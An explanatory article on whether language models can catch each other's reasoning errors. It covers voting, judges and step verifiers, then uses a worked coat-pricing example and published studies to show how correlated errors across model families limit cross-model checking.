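# Can different language models catch each other's reasoning errors and judge which reasoning is correct?

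## What does it mean for language models to check each other's reasoning?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. When asked a question in arithmetic or chemistry, a current model usually writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and some of those steps are wrong. One way to catch the mistakes is to use more models. Several can answer the same question and vote on the answer, one can check another's work for errors, or one can compare several attempts and choose the best. These are different tasks, and a system may do one well and another badly.

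### How a model writes a reasoning chain

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software around it picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. A *reasoning chain* is the sequence of steps a model writes this way before its final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it a chain of thought and attributes many recent gains in AI to training models to write such steps and giving them more computing time to do so. The model that writes the chain and the answer is the *solver*.

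Repeated attempts differ because of how the software picks tokens. Suppose a shop raises the price of an $80 coat by 25 percent and later cuts the new price by 20 percent, and a solver has to find the final price. The solver has correctly put the raised price at $100 and has just written "20 percent of". It may then give 100 a probability of 0.8 and 80 a probability of 0.2. Software that always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding) continues with 100, while software that draws at random according to the probabilities continues with 80 in about one attempt out of five, and every later step in that attempt builds on the wrong number.

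A setting called temperature, written T, controls how much the attempts vary. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become about 0.94 and 0.06, and as T approaches zero sampling becomes greedy decoding. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical range for producing varied chains.

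All of these attempts draw on the same underlying probabilities. A solver from another developer has different probabilities because it was trained differently. Developers first train a model on an enormous collection of text and other material. This stage, called pre-training, sets the numerical weights inside the model and produces a base model. Developers then refine the base model in post-training, where it may learn from worked examples or receive rewards for answers that people prefer. For mathematics and code, it may receive rewards for answers that a program can confirm, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

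A *model family* is a developer's line of models that share a base model or a training recipe. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the differences between models to their architecture, size, training data, training methods and way of splitting text into tokens. Models from different families can still be related through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student may pick up the teacher's habits, including bad ones. Researchers therefore have to measure whether two families tend to fail on the same questions (their *error correlation*).

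### One problem, three chains

The coat problem is small enough to show what each kind of check involves. Here are three chains that solvers might write.

| | Chain A | Chain B | Chain C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 25% of $80 is $20, so the raised price is $100. | 25% of $80 is $20, so the raised price is $100. | 25% of $80 is $20, so the raised price is $100. |
| Step 2 | 20% of $100 is $20. | 20% of $80 is $16. | A price cut that follows a price rise brings the price back to where it began. |
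| Step 3 | $100 − $20 = $80. | $100 − $16 = $84. | So the coat costs its original price. |
| Answer | $80 | $84 | $80 |

Chain A is valid. Chain B applies the discount to the old price and gets the wrong answer. Chain C gets the right answer using a false rule. The rule would fail if the shop had cut the price by 25 percent instead of 20, because the coat would then cost $75.

A vote over the three chains gives $80 by two to one. That is correct, although one of the two winning votes comes from the false rule in chain C. When all the chains come from one model, the procedure is *self-consistency*: sample the model many times and take its most frequent final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, write the rule as

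arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where aᵢ is the final answer of the i-th chain and 1(·) equals one if the condition holds and zero if it does not. Nothing in the formula refers to the steps. The method needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters, and it rests on the hypothesis that sound chains tend to agree on an answer while faulty ones scatter.

That hypothesis can fail. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes the vote as an estimate of the model's own distribution of answers, so a larger sample shows more accurately what the model usually answers. If a solver reaches the correct answer, $80, in 30 percent of its chains, a large vote settles on $80 as long as the other 70 percent are spread thinly over many wrong sums. But if 40 percent of the chains reach $84, the vote settles on that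 wrong answer, and further samples only make that result more certain.

A *judge* is a model that scores, ranks or chooses among several solutions. A good judge that reads all three chains picks chain A. A judge that solves the problem itself and only looks for a matching answer has no reason to prefer chain A to chain C, and might choose chain C because it reads more smoothly. Someone who grades only the final answer would count either choice as a success.

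A *verifier* takes one solution at a time and accepts it, rejects it, or points to its first faulty step. A competent verifier accepts chain A and rejects chains B and C at step 2. In *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the verifier receives a problem and steps numbered from 0, and must output the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. The right outputs for chains A, B and C are −1, 1 and 1. Zheng and colleagues count wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications as errors. They ask only for the earliest error because it is debatable whether later steps are wrong. Step 3 of chain B, for example, subtracts correctly but starts from an incorrect number.

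The literature uses these words loosely. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) use "verifier" for a model that ranks many candidate solutions so that the top one can be selected, which is a judge's job. The two roles also overlap. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) have a model estimate the probability that each step is correct, then multiply those probabilities to score the whole chain, so a step checker can also rank solutions. For example, if chain A's steps received 0.99, 0.95 and 0.98 and chain C's received 0.99, 0.10 and 0.95, A would score about 0.92 and C about 0.09.

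An *aggregator* reads several answers and writes a new one, as in mixture-of-agents. Unlike a vote or a judge, it can produce a correct answer when every answer it reads is wrong. For example, a fourth chain might miscalculate the price rise as $25, correctly take 20 percent off the resulting $105, and arrive at $84. Chain B also arrives at $84, so a vote between the two would be unanimous and wrong, and a judge would have no correct answer to choose. An aggregator could combine chain B's correct price rise with the fourth chain's correct treatment of the discount and write $80.

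### Having the right answer, choosing it, and finding the error

Papers often report that a group of models "can solve" some share of a set of questions, which may mean only that at least one response to each question in that share was correct. The usual measure is Pass@K, which *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines as the probability that at least one of K responses is correct. *Oracle selection* means choosing a correct response whenever the K responses include one. Its score equals Pass@K, and no method that only selects among those responses can score higher.

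Oracle selection requires the answer key, so nobody can use it on a question whose answer is unknown. It also overstates the solvers' ability when a question has few possible answers. With four options, ten random guesses include the correct one about 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰).

Picking out the correct answer is a separate task. Suppose five reasoning chains per question include a right answer on 90 questions out of 100, and a judge picks a right one on 75. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call this 15-point difference the generation-verification gap. Adding solvers may raise the 90 without raising the 75, because a larger pool also contains more wrong answers.

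Finding the error in a wrong chain is a separate task from voting on an answer or verifying a chain. A vote can select the right answer without any model identifying a mistake. A verifier that rejects chain B because it wrongly objects to the first step still gets credit for a correct rejection. A verifier that correctly faults step 2 still hasn't solved the problem. If it rejects every chain in the pool, some model has to produce a better one.

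### Why a right answer does not prove the chain valid

Valid steps from true premises can lead only to true conclusions. So if the answer key is right and the question has one reading, a wrong final answer shows that a premise was false or a step was invalid. But a correct final answer doesn't show that every step was valid. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a "flawed positive" as a chain whose final answer matches the reference although at least one of its steps is logically invalid. Chain C fits that definition.

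There are many routes to such a chain. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sort them into six kinds:

- **Numerical coincidence.** The solver simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4, which happens to be right.
- **An error that does not matter to the question.** The solver finds x = −5 where the truth is x = 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x.
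- **Generalising from a few cases.** The solver tests n = 1, 2 and 3, sees a pattern, and declares it true for every n.
- **An assumption nobody justified.** The solver treats a triangle as equilateral when looking for the largest area, and the largest one is in fact equilateral.
- **A skipped condition.** The solver divides by x without checking that x is not zero, and it turns out not to be.
- **A "miracle step".** After some confused work the correct value simply appears. Mang and colleagues think that memory of the answer from pre-training is a likely contributor.

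Training can preserve these habits. When developers reward a model only for its final answer, chains A and C earn the same reward, so training encourages the false rule as much as the correct calculation.

A faulty step is harder to define in a long chain of reasoning, because the solver may try an approach, make a mistake, notice that the approach isn't working and start again. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) separates errors that the solver never uses afterwards, errors that feed into a conclusion that is correct anyway, and errors that carry through to a wrong answer. A verifier needs a rule for how to treat errors that the solver abandons. The instructions in *OPV* (2025) tell the verifier to consider the whole solution, to allow for steps that the solver later corrects, and to go by the last reconsideration if there are several.

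A *false acceptance* occurs when a verifier or judge passes a wrong solution, and a *false rejection* when it rejects a correct one. These terms are clearer than "false positive", which Saad-Falcon and colleagues use when a verifier passes a wrong answer, and Mang and colleagues use when a solution has the right answer but unsound reasoning.

The two error rates also depend on what counts as correct, and scoring only the final answer can penalise the more careful verifier. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts a solution as correct if its final answer matches the key, so a verifier that rejects chain C for its false rule has committed a false rejection. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives each solution one label for its answer and another for the answer and derivation together. Chain C fails on the second label, so under that label the same rejection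 is correct.

How much a verifier helps depends on its two error rates and on the solver's accuracy. *Verifier gain* is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus the solver's own accuracy. If a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right, a verifier with a 10 percent false rejection rate and a 30 percent false acceptance rate passes 54 correct solutions and 12 wrong ones. About 82 percent of those 66 are correct, a gain of 22 points. If the solver gets 90 right, the same error rates leave 81 correct solutions and 3 wrong ones. About 96 percent of those are correct, so the gain is only 6 points.

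### Is checking easier than solving?

Much of this work rests on the hope that a model can recognise a good solution that it could not have produced. Sudoku is the standard example, because filling in the grid takes many trials but checking a finished grid takes a moment. The AI researcher Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* includes cases where checking is easier than solving and cases where it is not. Adding two 900-digit numbers is about as much work to check as to do. An essay can take longer to fact-check than to write, and a new diet takes seconds to propose but years to test. In an extreme case from computer science, anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will halt.

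Reasoning chains are somewhere in the middle. To find the error in chain B, a verifier must know which price the discount applies to. The solver got this wrong, and a verifier with the same misconception will accept the chain. Chain C is easier to refute, because one counterexample is enough. In general, a verifier must check every step to confirm a chain, but needs only one bad step to refute it. Debate between models relies on the fact that a reader has less to do once someone has pointed out the bad step.

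According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), work on models that correct themselves implicitly assumes that verification outperforms generation, but there are documented cases of the reverse. That paper uses "generation-verification gap" for the difference between the two abilities. A large gap in this sense favors checking, whereas a large gap in Saad-Falcon and colleagues' sense means that selection is failing.

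### Why the evidence comes from mathematics, code and multiple choice

Wei's essay also points out that preparation can make checking easy. Anyone with an answer key can grade a competition problem by comparing two numbers, and a thorough set of test cases makes a program similarly easy to check. Researchers who study verifiers must know which solutions are wrong to count false acceptances, so Zhou and colleagues chose problems with objective answers. The experimenters have the answers, but the verifier is given only the problem and the proposed solution, as it would be in real use.

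*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses four common kinds of grading. A program can check whether the answer matches the reference string exactly, check whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, so that 0.5 and 1/2 both pass, or run code against tests. A model can also compare the answer with the reference, which suits short factual answers that can be worded in several ways. This is a much easier task than judging a chain of reasoning without the reference.

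None of these graders examines the reasoning, so code with a bug can pass its tests and a guess can match the correct option. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, does check every step, but only in formal proofs, and models usually write their reasoning in ordinary prose. Researchers use human experts to check that prose, which is slow. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics. If the three disagreed, they added up to two more until three agreed, and they discarded the solution if three never did.

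Zhou and colleagues expect their findings to extend to any domain where correctness can be reliably defined and checked. That leaves out much of what people ask models to reason about, such as legal argument, medical advice and policy analysis, where there is seldom an answer key or ready agreement among experts.

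## Do different models make different mistakes?

A second model can catch an error only if it does not make the same one. How much models can gain from voting or checking each other therefore depends on how much their errors overlap.

### What independent errors would make possible

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out the best case, now known as the jury theorem. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and the members err independently. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the group grows. If each member is right less than half the time, the majority's accuracy falls toward zero instead.

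If three models are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right on 78.4 percent of questions. All three are wrong on 0.3³ = 2.7 percent. With 25 such models, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time.

Now suppose the models share a weakness that makes them all fail on 10 percent of questions, perhaps because they learned the same false rule. On the other 90 percent, each model errs independently with probability 2/9. Each model's accuracy is still 70 percent, because its error rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.3. The accuracy of the three-model majority barely changes, to 78.6 percent. But all three models are now wrong on 11 percent of questions (0.1 + 0.9 × (2/9)³), four times the earlier rate. Even a very large panel cannot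 exceed 90 percent accuracy, because every model fails on the same 10 percent of questions.

Someone who tested only the three-model vote would not notice a problem. The correlation between two models' errors is about 0.26, which would not look alarming either. Correlation is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when two models always fail on the same questions.

Most test questions have more than two possible answers, so two models can both be wrong and still disagree. A disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong, but comparing answers doesn't reveal the error when both models give the same wrong answer.

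### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of over 350 models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions, and Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. Picking at random among the wrong options would give a rate of 33 percent on HELM and 12.7 percent on Hugging Face. The models averaged 60 percent and 42.3 percent, and almost every pair was above the random rate.

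Those figures leave out the questions that only one of the two models got wrong, where a second model is useful. Kim and colleagues also looked at all the questions that at least one model of a pair missed. They estimate that two models of average accuracy from different developers gave the same answer on about 24 percent of these, on both leaderboards. On the rest, the answers differed, so a person comparing them would have known that at least one was wrong, but not which model to believe.

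Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models' errors more alike. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate at which two erring models agreed, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy had a larger effect there. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 14 points more often than two average models. On Hugging Face the difference was 5 points. So picking models from different developers makes their errors slightly less alike, while picking the most accurate models makes them more alike.

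Models from different companies can make nearly identical mistakes. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

Comparing pairs of different accuracy takes some care, because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree often just by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a similarity measure that corrects for this. They call it CAPA and define it as

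κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The term c_obs is the observed agreement. If two models give an option the probabilities p₁ and p₂, then p₁ × p₂ is the chance that both pick it. Goel and colleagues add up these products over a question's options and average the sums over all questions. The term c_exp is the agreement to expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(n − 1),

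where p̄ is the average probability that a model gives to the correct option and n is the number of options. The formula assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A κₚ of 0 means that two models agree no more than their accuracy implies, and a κₚ of 1 means that they always agree.

For example, suppose two models agree on 88 percent of a set of four-option questions and always put all their probability on one option. If each is right 90 percent of the time, c_exp is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.81, and κₚ is 0.36. If each is right only half the time, c_exp is about 0.33 and κₚ is 0.82. The weaker pair is much more alike, even though both pairs agree equally often.

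Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two collections of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both collections, including in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and in most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, where the samples are small.

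A measure without this correction can lead to the opposite conclusion. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tests 12 models on commonsense questions that contain a trap. The five most similar pairs all came from a group of weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. But similarity here is the number of questions both models fail divided by the number that at least one fails. Weak models score higher on this measure even when their errors are unrelated. Two independent models would score 0.43 if each failed 60 percent of the time, and 0.05 if each failed 10 percent of the time.

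Models' mistakes can also overlap heavily in specialised subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

When answers are numerical, researchers can also compare the size and direction of errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) does this for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

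Different small language models make somewhat different mistakes when they give rough estimates of unknown quantities. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between errors in two estimates from the same model, and 0.59 between errors in estimates from two different models. The average of n estimates whose errors correlate at ρ is about as good as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. By that formula, thirty estimates from one model are worth about 1.1 independent estimates, and one estimate from each of thirty models is worth about 1.65 in total.

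### Questions that every model gets wrong

The *co-failure rate*, β, of a group of models is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that any method of choosing among the models' answers has an accuracy of at most 1 − β, because on those questions it has only wrong answers to choose from. Oracle selection, which picks a correct answer whenever there is one, reaches this limit.

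The limit applies to votes, judges and routers (programs that decide which model should answer each question), but not to an aggregator that writes a new answer. Selection can improve on the best single model by at most 1 − β minus that model's accuracy, so a low β helps little if the best model's accuracy is already close to 1 − β.

Researchers more often report the average pairwise correlation between models' errors, but Chen shows that this average is not enough to determine β. The proof uses three models, A, B and C, each wrong half the time. Here are two ways their errors could fall across four equally common kinds of question.

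| Kind of question | Wrong models, case 1 | Wrong models, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both cases, each model misses two of the four kinds of question, and each pair of models misses exactly one kind together. Independent errors would overlap at the same rate (½ × ½ = ¼), so every pairwise correlation is zero. But β is 0 in case 1 and 25 percent in case 2, yet the majority is right on three kinds of question in case 2 and only one in case 1. Pairwise correlation therefore does not determine the ceiling or how close a vote will come to it.

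Chen measured β directly. The largest pool had 67 models from 21 developers and ranged from small models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Questions | Models | All models wrong | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Hard programming problems | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
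| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| GPQA Diamond, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

These rates are based on only 32 all-wrong questions in the whole table, and a single programming problem changes the β for programming by 1.6 points. Chen also left dedicated reasoning variants out of the 67 models, and the best single model scored only 83.6 percent on MATH-500. A pool that included models trained for long reasoning might well have a lower β.

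Even so, the models' errors in mathematics look more like the shared-cause example than like chance errors scattered across questions. Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the pairwise error correlations on MATH-500. It predicts that all 67 models will be wrong on 2.1 percent of the questions, but the observed figure is two and a half times that (90 percent interval 1.7 to 3.4 times). When Chen drew smaller groups of the 67 models at random, the prediction was accurate for groups of two and fell further below the observed figure as the groups grew. A block of questions that nearly every model gets wrong would produce this pattern.

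The two GPQA rows show how much question format matters. With four options, 52 random guesses would almost certainly include the correct one, so a β of zero is weak evidence that any model knew the answers. When Chen removed the options, all 18 models failed on 10 of 79 questions. Among the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66 to 51 percent.

Format may not fully explain the contrast. Adding models to a pool can lower β but cannot raise it, and the multiple-choice pool was almost three times as large. A program graded the multiple-choice answers, while a panel of five models compared the free responses with the reference answers and decided by majority. The number of free-response questions that every model got wrong would have been 19 if Chen had required all five graders to accept an answer, and 3 if one acceptance had been enough. However, the true rate could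 be higher than 12.7 percent, because the 79 questions are those for which Chen had a gradable answer from every model, and the questions left out were harder.

### Why models share errors

Even models with nothing else in common will fail together on questions that are hard for all of them. Researchers have examined this explanation for shared errors most closely. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kind of leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used. (Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers.) Their statistical model gives each language model an ability and each answer option a difficulty, so it treats the appeal of a wrong option as a property of the question. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess correlation between models shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

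This does not prove that the models are independent, because Jo and colleagues had to infer each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess correlation among them disappeared, since any question that they all missed counted as hard. The correlation reappeared as Jo and colleagues added models from other developers. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can make any pattern of errors look independent. They conclude that they cannot tell from their leaderboard experiments whether the models share errors or the questions are simply hard.

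Goel and colleagues tested the role of difficulty in another way. They sorted questions by the share of models that answered correctly and found nearly the same similarity at every level of difficulty, with a slight increase for the hardest questions. They infer that difficulty does not explain why similarity rises with capability. But they took their measure of difficulty from the models, so the problem that Jo and colleagues describe applies here too.

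The dispute matters little for predicting whether a second model will catch an error, because β counts any question that every model gets wrong, whatever the reason. It matters much more for choosing a remedy. If the questions are simply hard, a stronger model is needed, but if the models share a blind spot, a model with different training might be enough, even if it is no stronger.

A wrong answer key can make models appear to share an error when they have all answered correctly, because the same correct answer is marked wrong for each of them. As models improve, such cases make up more of their apparent errors, which could partly explain why agreement between models rises with accuracy. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded six physics benchmarks and traced 63 percent of the error cases they audited to faults in the benchmarks, such as wrong reference solutions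 and ambiguous questions.

Wrong answer keys seem to matter less for weaker models. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5 percent of the items as possible key errors, and removing them changed the models' shared error by only 5.3 percent. The co-failure rate is more sensitive to wrong keys, because a single one can make every model appear to fail a question. If five of the 17 MATH-500 questions counted as all-wrong had wrong keys, β would drop below 4 percent. Chen reduced this risk for the programming problems by keeping only those whose accepted reference solution passed the grader.

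The multiple-choice format can also create patterns in models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, studied 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions. It depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it probably explains little of the overlap in errors among strong models.

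Models may make similar mistakes because they share training data, but the evidence for this is indirect. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rises faster with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions than among base models. For instance, the base version of Falcon3 7B had a κₚ of 0.04 with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.02 with that of Mistral 7B. For the instruction-tuned versions, the figures were 0.17 and 0.16. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar instruction data, but did not compare the datasets.

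They also tested whether a different architecture makes a model's errors more distinctive, using a version of Falcon3 built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design. Among base models, the two Falcons were more alike (0.06) than the Falcon transformer was to Llama or Mistral. After instruction tuning, the two Falcons scored 0.11, lower than the Falcon transformer scored with either Llama or Mistral. These are too few models to show how much architecture matters.

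In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller two models' responses became when compressed together rather than separately. They then removed the part of this reduction that length and character frequencies would explain. Pairs with less structure in common were less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten separate benchmarks, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation between structural difference and shared errors was modest, at −0.22. Five-model groups selected for this kind of difference gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for other equally accurate groups. Tieman and Markou's intuition is that developers are converging on similar data, architectures and training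 pipelines, perhaps with some distillation.

Distillation could also pass errors from one model to another. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to exclude this effect, and similarity still rose with accuracy. That does not rule out distillation, since one developer can train a model on the outputs of another developer's model. None of these studies tested the effect directly by comparing models distilled from the same teacher model with otherwise similar models trained without that teacher.

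Models from different families make errors that are correlated almost as strongly as those of models from the same family. In a pool of 15 models, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mixture of easier tests, and 0.40 and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. For rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports no distinguishable difference. These results suggest that most of the overlap comes from something that models from different developers have in common, whether in their training or in the questions. Separating the effects of training and questions would require a way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

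## Does a vote across different models beat repeated samples of one?

Repeated samples of one model fail together more often than different models do. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports an average error correlation, across five benchmarks, of 0.68 among samples of one model, 0.52 among models of one family, and 0.47 among models of different families. A vote across models therefore has a better chance of correcting an error. But models also differ in strength, and a plain vote gives weak models the same weight as strong ones.

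### Why more samples of one model stop helping

A vote over repeated samples removes errors that a model makes only now and then. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, taking 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school mathematics from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. But as the coat problem showed, more samples do not help when the model's most common answer is wrong.

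Different models can avoid this if their mistakes scatter. Suppose five models attempt the coat problem. Two answer $80, one takes the discount from the old price and answers $84, one forgets the price rise and answers $64, and one forgets the discount and answers $100. The correct answer wins with two votes out of five. It would lose if all three of the wrong models had answered $84, which they could do without making the same mistake. (Subtracting 20 percent from 25 percent and raising the price by the remaining 5 percent also gives $84.)

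Long reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more repetitive. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3, which can answer with or without a long reasoning chain. The weights are the same either way, so only the reasoning differs. Each size answered every question eight times in each mode, and Althoubi calculated how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. They matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). For the larger model on MATH-500, the rate rose from 30 to 49 percent.

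Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9 to 13.6 percent on average. These are the problems where the spread of wrong answers can decide a vote. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and voting on MATH-500 recovered about a quarter of the accuracy still available, with or without reasoning. With reasoning, the errors that remain after a vote are fewer but more consistent, so more samples are unlikely to fix them.

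Strong agreement among a model's samples is therefore weaker evidence that their answer is correct than it looks. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs by members of a graduate course, who drew 50 samples per question. In 77 percent of cases on GPQA Diamond, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) attributes most of the agreement behind GPT-4.1's wrong answers to a steady preference for one answer on each question. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and Ding did not test models trained for long reasoning.

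### Four ways to choose among twelve answers

Liu tested whether other models can help choose among one model's answers. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and four selectors chose from the same 12. Two were self-consistency and oracle selection. The other two worked as follows.

- Self-scoring has Qwen rate each of its solutions from 0 to 10 and takes the one with the highest rating.
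- The cross-model vote has DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 solve the problem once each. They do not see Qwen's solutions or each other's, so there is no debate. The selector takes the candidate answer that most of them reached, and breaks ties by how often Qwen gave each answer.

The table shows the percentage of problems on which each selector chose a correct answer. AIME is an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers.

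| Benchmark | Problems | Self-consistency | Self-scoring | Cross-model vote | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 674 | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
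| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 1,319 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 97.9 |

The cross-model vote beat self-consistency on every benchmark. On AIME 2024, it chose a correct answer whenever the pool contained one. On GPQA Diamond, it gained only 2.6 points, or about five questions, which could easily be chance.

Self-scoring, in which Qwen rated its own solutions, did worst. It fell below self-consistency on five benchmarks, tied on one and led by 0.1 points on MMLU-Pro, so Qwen's ratings were a poorer guide than counting its answers. Liu concludes that a model cannot judge its own candidate solutions. However, Liu tried only one prompt, which had Qwen rate each solution separately, and acknowledges that a more elaborate prompt could narrow the gap.

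Liu also tested four reward models, which are trained to score solutions. The best, AceMath-72B, tied with the vote on AIME 2024 and came within a point of it on MATH-500. All four did worse than self-consistency on GPQA Diamond, which falls outside the mathematics they were trained on.

### How much of the gain comes from stronger solvers?

The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to six problems. Liu's 95 percent intervals run from 40 to 73 percent for the cross-model vote and from 20 to 53 percent for self-consistency. Liu reports p = 0.001 from a test that resamples the problems. The cross-model vote did better on all six problems where the results differed, which would happen one time in 64 if either method were equally likely to do better on each. That is decent evidence of a real gain, but weaker than Liu's p-value suggests.

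The scores are also low for these models. The cross-model vote reached 46.2 percent on MMLU-Pro, whereas Chen measured 85 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone on a sample of the same benchmark. Liu lists decoding temperatures but no length limit, so truncated solutions are one possible cause. Strict grading is another. Liu says GPQA was graded by matching option letters, yet discusses free-form answers to it, including two correct ones that the grader rejected because of their format. Such problems may affect some selectors more than others.

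A more basic difficulty is that the panel members solve the problems themselves. If they are stronger than Qwen, the vote benefits from their ability as well as from the variety of their errors. DeepSeek alone, using self-consistency, scored 63.3 percent on AIME 2024, more than the cross-model vote scored when choosing among Qwen's answers. When DeepSeek wrote the 12 solutions and Qwen joined the panel, the cross-model vote scored 83.3 percent, again 20 points above self-consistency. But Claude and Kimi were still on the panel and may have been stronger than DeepSeek.

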